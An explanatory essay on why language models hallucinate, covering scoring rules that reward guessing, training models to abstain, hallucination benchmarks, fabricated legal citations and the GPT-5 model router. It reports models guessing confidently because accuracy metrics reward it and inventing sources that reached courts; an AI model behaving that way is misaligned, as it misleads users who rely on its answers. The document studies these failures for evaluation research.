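Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing someone's birthday at random. Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better than saying "I don't know" when the search finds nothing useful.

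Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing hallucinations.

OpenAI shows the effect with two of its small models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

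Benchmark scores favour guessing indirectly, because developers use them to choose between training data, methods and versions of a model. Training can also reward guessing directly. In *reinforcement learning*, a training program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) points out that the standard version for problems with checkable solutions gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In training too, then, a wrong guess scores no lower than saying "I don't know", and a lucky guess scores higher.

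### Deducting points for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability q of being right, the average score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

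This is positive only when q is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average, so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure would score 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. The same two models do as follows at other targets:

| Confidence | t = 0, no deduction | t = 0.5, deduct 1 | t = 0.75, deduct 3 | t = 0.9, deduct 9 |
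|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 text gives the deduction for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The formula gives 3, and so does the *Nature* version.)

School examinations have penalised wrong answers for decades. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty and to add it to the benchmarks that developers already care about. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often will score best when the penalty is small, and one that often declines to answer will score best when it is large. Stating it lets one model adjust how readily it answers and do well whatever the penalty. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. A tester can check it by comparing the model's answers at different penalties, without asking the model how confident it is.

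### Whether new scoring would change the models

In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version adds an experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers used the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

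Under ordinary grading, this method reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method beat the unmodified model at deductions of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The comparison at 0 is less clean because the researchers changed the method there to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

This shows that stated penalties would give developers a reason to adopt such a method, but not that developers would adopt it or that telling an existing model about the penalty is enough. Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the target rose, but at deductions of 3 and 9 all four unmodified models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

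Mohamadi and colleagues found that stated penalties had even less effect. They tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of questions wrong. The two results differ partly because of the tests, since a model may detect a gap in its knowledge of obscure dates more easily than a mistake in its calculations. In both cases, though, the models had learned during training to answer, and an instruction in the prompt did not undo this.

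GPT-5-thinking-mini also complicates the argument. OpenAI trained it to abstain on half of the SimpleQA questions before anyone had reformed the leaderboards. Better scoring would remove a disincentive to abstain, but a developer that wants fewer hallucinations can accept a slightly lower accuracy score without waiting for that change.

Users may not want a model that abstains this much. InfoQ (2025) quotes a Hacker News forum commenter who noted that more than half of the responses would be "I don't know" and concluded that "Nobody would use something that did that". A product that declines too often is useless, but the 52% comes from a test full of obscure questions, such as the years when the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. The model should abstain far less on everyday questions. And o4-mini, which almost never abstained, got only two percentage points more right, so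 most of the newer model's abstentions probably replaced wrong answers. A stated target would also let users who prefer a guess ask for one.

### Training a model to abstain

The most direct test is to put the penalty into the training reward. Mohamadi and colleagues gave small Qwen models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed deduction for a wrong answer. On logic puzzles, the model trained without a deduction was wrong about 15% of the time and almost never abstained. With a deduction of 1, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a deduction of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

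Their results on competition mathematics show the cost more clearly:

| Deduction in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A deduction of 1 reduced wrong answers by about five percentage points and correct answers by only one. Raising the deduction from 1 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 3.5 points, but it also reduced correct answers by nearly 25. That could be worthwhile in medicine, where an error can do serious harm, but it would not be for homework help. The system can recover some of the lost answers by passing questions the first model declines to answer to a less cautious model. This brought accuracy on the mathematics problems to 90%, with an average of 1.58 model calls per question.

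Each of these models has one fixed level of caution. Kalai and colleagues' proposal needs a single model that adjusts its caution to a target in the prompt, which proved harder to train. Mohamadi and colleagues' attempt produced only a weak response to the stated penalty, and an earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, produced none. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes Explicit Risk Thresholding's failure to a common training algorithm.

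The algorithm generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. At t = 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the adjusted rewards are also 1 and −1. At t = 0.9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the adjusted rewards are again 1 and −1. The adjustment removes the larger penalty, so the model can't learn from it. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the larger penalty usually disappeared.

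He and colleagues left out the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets, which would otherwise have made training unstable. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 then increased their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy is still below the 90% the user asked for.

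It isn't yet clear that this kind of training beats a simpler method, in which the model reports its confidence and a separate rule discards answers whose confidence is below the target. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats such a filter as the standard that training has to beat. In He and colleagues' comparison on a 30-billion-parameter model, the two approaches made similar numbers of errors when they answered the same share of questions, although the trained model could be made more cautious. Another option, used in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), is to generate several answers to each question, group them by meaning and base the training reward on how far they agree.

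Training to abstain has so far worked better for mathematics than for facts. On recent competition problems, He and colleagues' model generally met or exceeded the target accuracy. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the 4-billion-parameter model got under 5% right when it had to answer every question, so it should have abstained almost every time. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 39 for a model trained without any penalty. It lost fewer points overall, which suggests that it answered less often, but its answers were hardly more reliable. He and colleagues attribute the shortfall to missing knowledge, which leaves few questions that the model could get right. The larger model had almost the same shortfall.

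## How often current models get facts wrong

Published error rates for GPT-5 with reasoning range from under 1% to 87%. The tests differ in the kinds of questions they use and in what counts as an error, and only some of them let the model search the web.

### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, a 2024 benchmark, is the usual starting point. Each question has one short, undisputed answer that should not change over time. The test was hard for models answering from their weights alone, and GPT-5's reasoning model got 40% of it wrong at launch. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model got 95.1% right with web search. About 3% of the questions are probably faulty, so scores can hardly improve further.

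SimpleQA Verified, the revised version of SimpleQA, is still useful for comparing models when they answer without search. But both versions consist of isolated questions with short answers, while people also ask chatbots for long explanations and follow-up answers.

### AA-Omniscience and the option to decline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test of memory, built for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. An automated system writes questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, then rewrites or discards any that are ambiguous or too easy for leading models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

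The model has no search or other tools and is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades the response. For the coke question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain of the value, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses. Then

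index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and each wrong answer cancels out a correct one. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 results. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, and added new ones.

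Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an index of 54. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a much lower hallucination rate for Carbon than the 11% that Artificial Analysis lists for the model's high reasoning setting. Voss may have confused Carbon with Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model that has the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' page, 4%.

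The index and the rate together reveal how many questions a model got right. If C is the share of correct answers and h the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is h(1 − C). The index divided by 100 is therefore C − h(1 − C), which rearranges to

C = (index/100 + h) / (1 + h)

For Carbon, this gives (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or about 59% correct. The model answered 11% of the remaining 41% wrongly, which is just under 5% of all questions, and declined or only partly answered the other 37%. A rate of 4.2% would have meant about 56% correct, 2% wrong and 42% declined or partly answered. The share of Carbon's answers that were wrong would still have been below the 4.2% that Voss's headline might suggest.

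Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 knows more of the answers but rarely abstains. At its maximum reasoning setting it got 68% right, the highest share of any model on the page, but its index was only 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. The table compares the two models, with figures worked out from the published scores and rounded:

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
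|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly correct | 37 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Chance that a full answer is wrong | 7% | 24% |
| Index (a wrong answer costs 1 point) | 54 | 46 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 9 points | 18 | −130 |

Fable would be the better choice for someone who can easily check every answer, because it gives more correct ones. Carbon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a correct one. The last row uses the 9-point deduction that Kalai and colleagues propose for a user who wants 90% confidence. Fable might have declined to answer more often if Artificial Analysis had told the models about a penalty that large.

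Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes Carbon's score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable. This seems harsh, because about 37 of the 46 points Carbon lost came from questions it declined or answered only in part. The system also selects questions that are hard for leading models, so the score does not show how Carbon would do on everyday ones. The article's headline calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Argon has a lower hallucination rate. Argon is outside the top three on the index, so it can have answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

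Models have clearly improved since the first results in November 2025. Only three models then had an index above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% right with a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about half of all questions wrongly. In a later round on the old questions, Artificial Analysis reported a highest accuracy of 57% and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on version 1.1, so the rise can't be due to easier questions. It probably isn't due to leaked questions either, because across 86 models, scores on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published were almost identical to scores on those it keeps private.

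### HalluHard and claims that need a source

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to resemble a longer research conversation. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the model being tested to cite sources for its factual claims at every turn.

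A grading system then splits the answers into individual claims, searches the web and opens the cited sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a claim correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrongly described its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader instead looks for packages, functions or other code elements that don't exist. If it finds even one, the whole response counts as a hallucination.

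To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three cited subjects and checked up to five claims per answer. They used all 200 programming questions. The table gives the hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without search:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
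| The same with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

HalluHard counts a true statement as a hallucination if the model attaches the wrong source to it, so the 86% figure for Opus 4.5 without search on medicine is not the share of its statements that were false. A model without search has to supply both the fact and a document that supports it without looking either up. Wrong citations are still a serious failure for someone who relies on them, such as a lawyer, but the figure overstates the problem for someone who only wants the fact.

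Both models were among the strongest at the start of 2026, and their developers have since replaced them. Newer models may well do better, since the average rate fell from 64.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. More reasoning helps less reliably. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Reasoning made no meaningful difference for DeepSeek's models.

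In the subjects that require citations, error rates rose as the conversation went on. Each answer depends on the whole conversation so far, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Error rates fell in programming, where conversations tended to narrow from a broad request to a specific repair, leaving less room for invented code.

Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about invented things. The models abstained more often on the invented items than on the obscure real ones. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' finding that partly recognizing a name can keep a model from saying "I don't know". It also means that a test using only invented names would make models look more cautious than they are with real but little-known subjects.

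### Whether web search helps

Search lowers errors in most of these comparisons, often by a lot. GPT-5 often fails SimpleQA questions without search but nearly always gets them right with it. Search also helps on tests where the model already made few errors. On three tests of long factual answers, GPT-5's reasoning model has error rates of 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% without search (OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*) and 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% with it (OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*).

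HalluHard has two exceptions. With search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate rose by about two percentage points on law, and Opus 4.5's rose by about three on programming. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so increases this small could easily be due to chance. They are weak evidence that search does harm, but they do suggest that it doesn't help every model with every subject.

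Search also reduced faulty references proportionally more than unsupported content. On the research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, and the share whose content the source did not support from 73.8% to 51.6%. A working link to a real paper is therefore poor evidence that the paper supports the claim. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model may then write about a paper's details when it has access only to the title and summary.

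Opus 4.5's error rate on the same measure fell much more, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Its choice of sources may be part of the reason. It cited far more encyclopaedic pages than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers. Encyclopaedia pages are easier to open and summarise, so the lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean Opus reads scientific papers more accurately.

Google's FACTS benchmark tests memory and search separately. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got 30.6% right from memory and 73.2% with search, while GPT-5 got 55.8% and 77.7%. The two parts use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't measure exactly how much search helps. Still, a model with a weak memory score can come close to a stronger one when both can search. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the three, got only 83.8%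 of the search questions right.

### News answers and court filings

Benchmark questions may not resemble what people ask, so evidence from ordinary use matters too. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how AI assistants answer questions about the news. The data site Voronoi reports that the assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases evaluated, across languages and regions.

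The 45% rate is for whole answers, and the rate for individual statements could be much lower. If each statement had an independent 6% chance of being wrong, for example, about 46% of ten-statement answers would contain at least one error. News is also hard for language models because much of it is newer than their training text. The assistant then has to find the right report and summarise it faithfully, and HalluHard suggests that models are still weak at summarising faithfully. The assistants in the study are now at least a year old, so the newest ones may have a different rate.

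Invented sources sometimes get past the people who are supposed to check them. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court fined two lawyers more than $110,000 over filings with 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. Voss also reports that the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund for a review priced at about AU$440,000 after readers found invented academic references in it.

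The count comes second-hand from an article whose figure for Carbon conflicts with the original source, so it deserves some caution. Even an accurate count wouldn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The eightfold rise could reflect wider use of AI, closer checking by judges and opposing lawyers, or both. It doesn't show that models became worse, and the AA-Omniscience results suggest that they improved over the same period. The tracker also misses any invented citation that nobody noticed. The cases do show that these errors regularly get into professional work, despite the lawyer's duty to check it.

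### Why the figures differ so widely

GPT-5 with reasoning illustrates the differences well, because several groups tested it without search at around the same time:

| Test | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | A false claim in a long answer | 1.1% |
| SimpleQA | A wrong answer to a short question | 40% |
| AA-Omniscience, 2025 version | A wrong answer to an expert question | 49% of all questions, or 81% of those it did not get right |
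| HalluHard | A claim without a source that supports it, or a response with invented code | 65% on average, 87% on research questions |

Difficulty accounts for much of this range. LongFact, which makes up two of OpenAI's three tests of long answers, covers topics that many web pages discuss. The model can also choose which facts to mention, so it can leave out a date it doesn't know. Each question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience asks for one particular fact, so the model has to recall it, guess or decline to answer.

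The choice of denominator can matter just as much. The two AA-Omniscience figures in the table describe the same set of answers, but a company that wants its model to look good could quote the share of all questions answered wrongly, while a critic could quote the hallucination rate. A model that learns more facts can even end up with a higher hallucination rate, because its wrong answers make up a larger share of the questions it has not answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 20/60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, it has 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 declined. Its hallucination rate doubles to 20/30, or 67%, even though users are clearly better off.

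Graders make mistakes too. SAFE, an older grading method, checks claims only against the snippets in search results, so it can reject a true claim when the supporting passage is further down the page. Fan and colleagues compared several graders with human judgements on about 120 claims about research papers. SAFE agreed with the humans 81.8% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and their own grader agreed 87.9% of the time. The two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. This level of disagreement doesn't cast doubt on a drop from 84% to 30%, but it would make small differences between models hard to trust, especially on difficult material. Changes in grading can also shift scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated four of its tests in August, including AA-Omniscience, better grading slightly raised models' scores on its overall index.

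Most of these figures also come from asking each question once. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the index hardly changed. But individual answers can change from one run to the next even when the average over thousands of questions is stable. The later discussion of inconsistent answers therefore covers the repeated questioning by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity.

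## How a router picks a model and where it goes wrong

Most of these error rates describe one model at one setting, but in August 2025 a router picked which version of GPT-5 answered a ChatGPT user. In OpenAI's tests on SimpleQA without search, the fast model got 46% of questions right and the reasoning model got 55%. A user's chance of a correct answer therefore depended partly on a choice the router made in the background.

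### Why a company would use a router

Sending every request to the strongest model would avoid the problem but waste a lot of money and time. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) puts the average cost of GPT-4 at $24.70 per million tokens and that of Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker open model, at $0.24. Someone who wants a synonym or a short thank-you note gains almost nothing from a model that costs about 100 times as much. Reasoning models also make people wait, sometimes for several minutes.

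Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports two further arguments for routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies it, pointed out that older models can go on answering questions about facts that don't change. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, said that a company can upgrade one model without disturbing the others. (Some of the researchers behind RouteLLM worked at Anyscale.)

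A router should use the strong model when the expected gain in quality is worth more than the extra cost. Suppose a better answer is worth B, the strong model costs C more per request, and P is the probability that its answer would be the better one. If the two answers are otherwise equally good, the strong model is worth using when

P × B > C, or P > C/B

If a better answer is worth 10 cents (B) and the strong model costs 3 cents more (C), the router should use the strong model whenever the probability that it will give a better answer (P) is above 0.3. A company can choose B and C, or at least set a budget that implies them. P is harder to determine because the router has to estimate it from the request before either model has answered.

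### How RouteLLM learns to predict

Ong and colleagues' router estimates the probability that the strong model would win a comparison on a request q, written P(win_s | q). It uses the strong model if

P(win_s | q) ≥ α

The threshold α corresponds to C/B, and raising it sends more requests to the weak model.

The training data came mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. This provided about 65,000 usable comparisons between 64 models. On average, each pair of models accounted for fewer than 0.1% of the comparisons, which was too few to learn from. The researchers therefore grouped the models into ten tiers by their Arena scores, and counted the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They discarded the answers and kept only the prompts and the winners. They then trained the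 predictor to assign as high a probability as possible to the votes people had cast.

The researchers tried four kinds of predictor. One gives more weight to votes on past prompts similar in meaning to the new one. Another, matrix factorisation, comes from recommendation systems and learns a score for how well each model suits each prompt. The other two are language models, the small BERT and the larger Llama 3 8B, which the researchers trained further to output the probability. Even the most expensive predictor added no more than 0.4% to the cost of generating an answer with GPT-4.

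To score a router, Ong and colleagues calculate how much of the difference between the two models it recovers:

gap recovered = (router's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score)

A router that picks at random has to send about half of all requests to GPT-4 to recover half the gap, and a useful router needs to send fewer. The table shows the share each approach had to send, using the best of the four predictors in each case:

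| Test | Random choice | Trained on Arena votes | Trained on votes and extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (open-ended questions) | 49% | 25% | 13% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50% | 54% | 34% |

For MT Bench and GSM8K, the extra data was about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, at a cost of around $700. For MMLU, it was about 1,500 questions with known answers, from a part of the benchmark that the researchers did not use for testing.

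The routers trained only on Arena votes were hardly better than chance on exam questions and slightly worse than chance on mathematics. Ong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of similar prompts in the Arena data. Their similarity scores between the training data and each test support this: 0.61 for MT Bench and just under 0.5 for the other two. Adding exam questions brought a clear improvement, even though they made up less than 2% of the training data. This is encouraging for a company that knows what its customers will ask, but a general chatbot gets requests of every kind, so some will always be unfamiliar to its router.

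The paper's summary says that routing can cut costs by more than half "without sacrificing response quality", which seems too generous. Recovering half the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 on MT Bench meant a score of 8.8, or 95% of GPT-4's 9.3. But since 8.8 is halfway between the two models' scores, Mixtral alone must have scored about 8.3, or 89% of GPT-4's score. The largest saving, a factor of 3.66, is relative to a random router with the same score, not to using GPT-4 for everything.

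The evidence that a router can handle new models is more impressive. Ong and colleagues used the same routers, without retraining, on two pairs of models absent from the training data. To recover 80% of the gap between the large and small versions of Llama 3.1 on MT Bench, the best router sent 29% of requests to the large one, compared with 76% for random choice. For Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 36% and 72%. The routers had evidently learned something about which prompts are hard for weaker models in general, which is useful to a company that replaces its models every few months.

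*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) calls RouteLLM the most prominent method that learns from preferences. Preferences are an imperfect guide to accuracy, because a fluent answer with a wrong date can still win a vote. Ong and colleagues found that routers trained on the same data could get very different results on the same test for no clear reason. A company would therefore have to test a router on its own users' requests before relying on it.

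### Trying the weak model first

A *cascade* lets the weak model answer first and calls a stronger one only if the answer looks poor, rather than predicting which model a request needs. Ong and colleagues cite FrugalGPT, which queries models in turn until one gives a reliable response, and AutoMix, in which a small model checks its own answer before the system decides whether to pass the request on.

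A cascade has more information than a router because it can check the weak model's answer. It also costs little more when the weak model is cheap. Suppose the weak model costs 1 unit per request, the strong model costs 100, and 20 of every 100 requests need the strong one. For those 100 requests, a perfect router would cost 80 + 2,000 = 2,080 units, and a perfect cascade would cost 100 + 2,000 = 2,100. The main disadvantage is delay, since users with hard questions wait for both models. Ong and colleagues used a single model per request for this reason.

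A cascade also depends on detecting when the first answer is bad. As the evidence on guessing shows, many models give wrong answers as confidently as right ones, and a convincing wrong answer would stop the cascade too early. Mohamadi and colleagues' two-model system avoided some of these errors because they had trained the first model to decline to answer when unsure.

### The router in GPT-5

GPT-5 had a fast model, a reasoning model and mini versions of both. Some paying users could also choose a Pro setting, which ran the reasoning model with additional computation in parallel. OpenAI based the router's choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent, such as a prompt containing "think hard about this". Such a phrase could improve the answer because it made the router more likely to choose the reasoning model.

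OpenAI continued to train the router on data from real use, including when people switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes that the company did not disclose the router's architecture, so outsiders can't tell how closely it resembles RouteLLM. The training data probably has a similar weakness, because someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch models or complain. Measured correctness can make up for this only on questions whose answers OpenAI can check.

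Usage limits could override the router's choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025) reports that Plus subscribers could initially send 100 messages every three hours before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model. They could select the reasoning model for up to 200 messages a week, but switching to it from ordinary GPT-5 did not count towards this limit. According to VentureBeat, within a week of the launch OpenAI had added "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes and raised the weekly limit to 3,000 messages. Users who reached the new limit got the mini reasoning model.

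A user who reached the limit and was moved to a mini model could have got far fewer correct answers to obscure factual questions. On SimpleQA, the mini reasoning model abstained on about half of the questions and got less than half as many right as the full version. Web search should have reduced the difference.

### Moving the decision boundary

After the launch, Altman promised, among other changes, to adjust the router's *decision boundary*, which separates requests sent to the fast model from those sent to the reasoning model. According to The Decoder, the aim was to match tasks to models more reliably. In RouteLLM, the boundary lies where the estimated probability equals α. Lowering α sends more requests to the strong model, including easy ones that don't need it. Better estimates can route individual requests correctly without raising costs as much.

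Suppose 10% of prompts are hard and a router sends 80% of these to the strong model. The weak model answers the other 20% of the hard prompts, which is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2% of all prompts. In 20 independent prompts, the chance that the weak model gets at least one hard prompt is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Over 100 prompts, it is about 87%.

The table compares this router with one that has a lower threshold. The shares of hard and easy prompts in the first two rows are invented, and the rest follows from them:

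| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts sent to the strong model | 80% | 95% |
| Easy prompts sent to the strong model | 10% | 30% |
| All prompts sent to the strong model | 17% | 36.5% |
| Hard prompts left to the weak model, as a share of all prompts | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of at least one of these in 20 prompts | 33% | 10% |

With the lower threshold, the router sends only a quarter as many hard prompts to the weak model, but it uses the strong model more than twice as often. Most of the extra calls to the strong model are for easy prompts, because easy prompts outnumber hard ones nine to one.

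Real prompts from one person are not independent. If the router regularly underestimates how hard chemistry questions are, a chemist may run into the problem every day, while someone who mostly asks for recipes never does. The 33% is also not the chance of getting a wrong answer, because the weak model will sometimes get a hard question right and the strong model will sometimes get it wrong.

### Faults that a user might notice

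A router can mistake a short, plainly worded question for an easy one. The blueberry question looks easy enough for a child, yet GPT-5's fast model did badly on it. A router can also mistake a long, technical-looking request for a hard one when it only needs its spelling corrected. RouteLLM's poor results on unfamiliar questions suggest that this problem is hard to fix in general, since a router has to learn which simple-looking questions cause trouble. People can also deliberately reword a request to make a router choose a different model.

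A router can switch models partway through a conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in September 2025 that the safety routing OpenAI was then testing worked message by message, and compared it to the routing of requests that need extra thought (quoted in Willison, 2025). If ordinary routing worked the same way, a user could get the reasoning model for a question about a contract and the fast model for a brief follow-up about one of its clauses, even though the follow-up might need just as much care. The fast model would also be working from a conversation that contained any mistakes the reasoning model had made.

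You gave Goldman another explanation for inconsistent answers. He believed the GPT-5 router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, and that combining their responses introduced contradictions. He could not confirm this, and OpenAI describes the router only as choosing a model. Switching models between messages could cause contradictions across a conversation even if the system never combines responses, and a single model can contradict itself within one answer, as happened in the blueberry response.

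If the router stops working, as it did on launch day, the system needs a default model. A weak model is cheap and can handle heavy traffic, but users then get worse answers without seeing an error message. Sending everyone to the strong model would be expensive for the company, but users would notice the outage much less, apart from the longer wait.

Users may also have trouble finding out which model answered. The Decoder reported that OpenAI showed the model's name when a user hovered over the "Regenerate" button, and Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This helps people who already suspect a switch, but most have no reason to check. In March 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking would fall back to GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select from the model menu.

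OpenAI also let administrators of its Enterprise plan redirect reasoning requests from Auto to a mini model. Employees at two companies could therefore choose Auto, ask the same hard question and get answers from different models, even if both routers correctly classified the question as needing reasoning.

### The December 2025 rollback

OpenAI stopped automatic routing to reasoning for hundreds of millions of users four months after it launched GPT-5. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* that users of the Free plan and of Go, a cheap subscription, would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default. They could still use reasoning by selecting Thinking from a menu.

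The router increased the use of reasoning from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to Altman's figures from shortly after the launch, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. But the article also relays a Wired report, based on a source familiar with the matter, that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. Reasoning could take minutes, and many users didn't want to wait.

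The change removed the automatic option and left only the manual one, which users already had, so the aim OpenAI gave in its release note, "to maximize choice", is hard to accept. OpenAI told Wired, more plausibly, that feedback showed Free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. This agrees with the anonymous source's account, though neither OpenAI nor the source gave figures for how far daily use fell.

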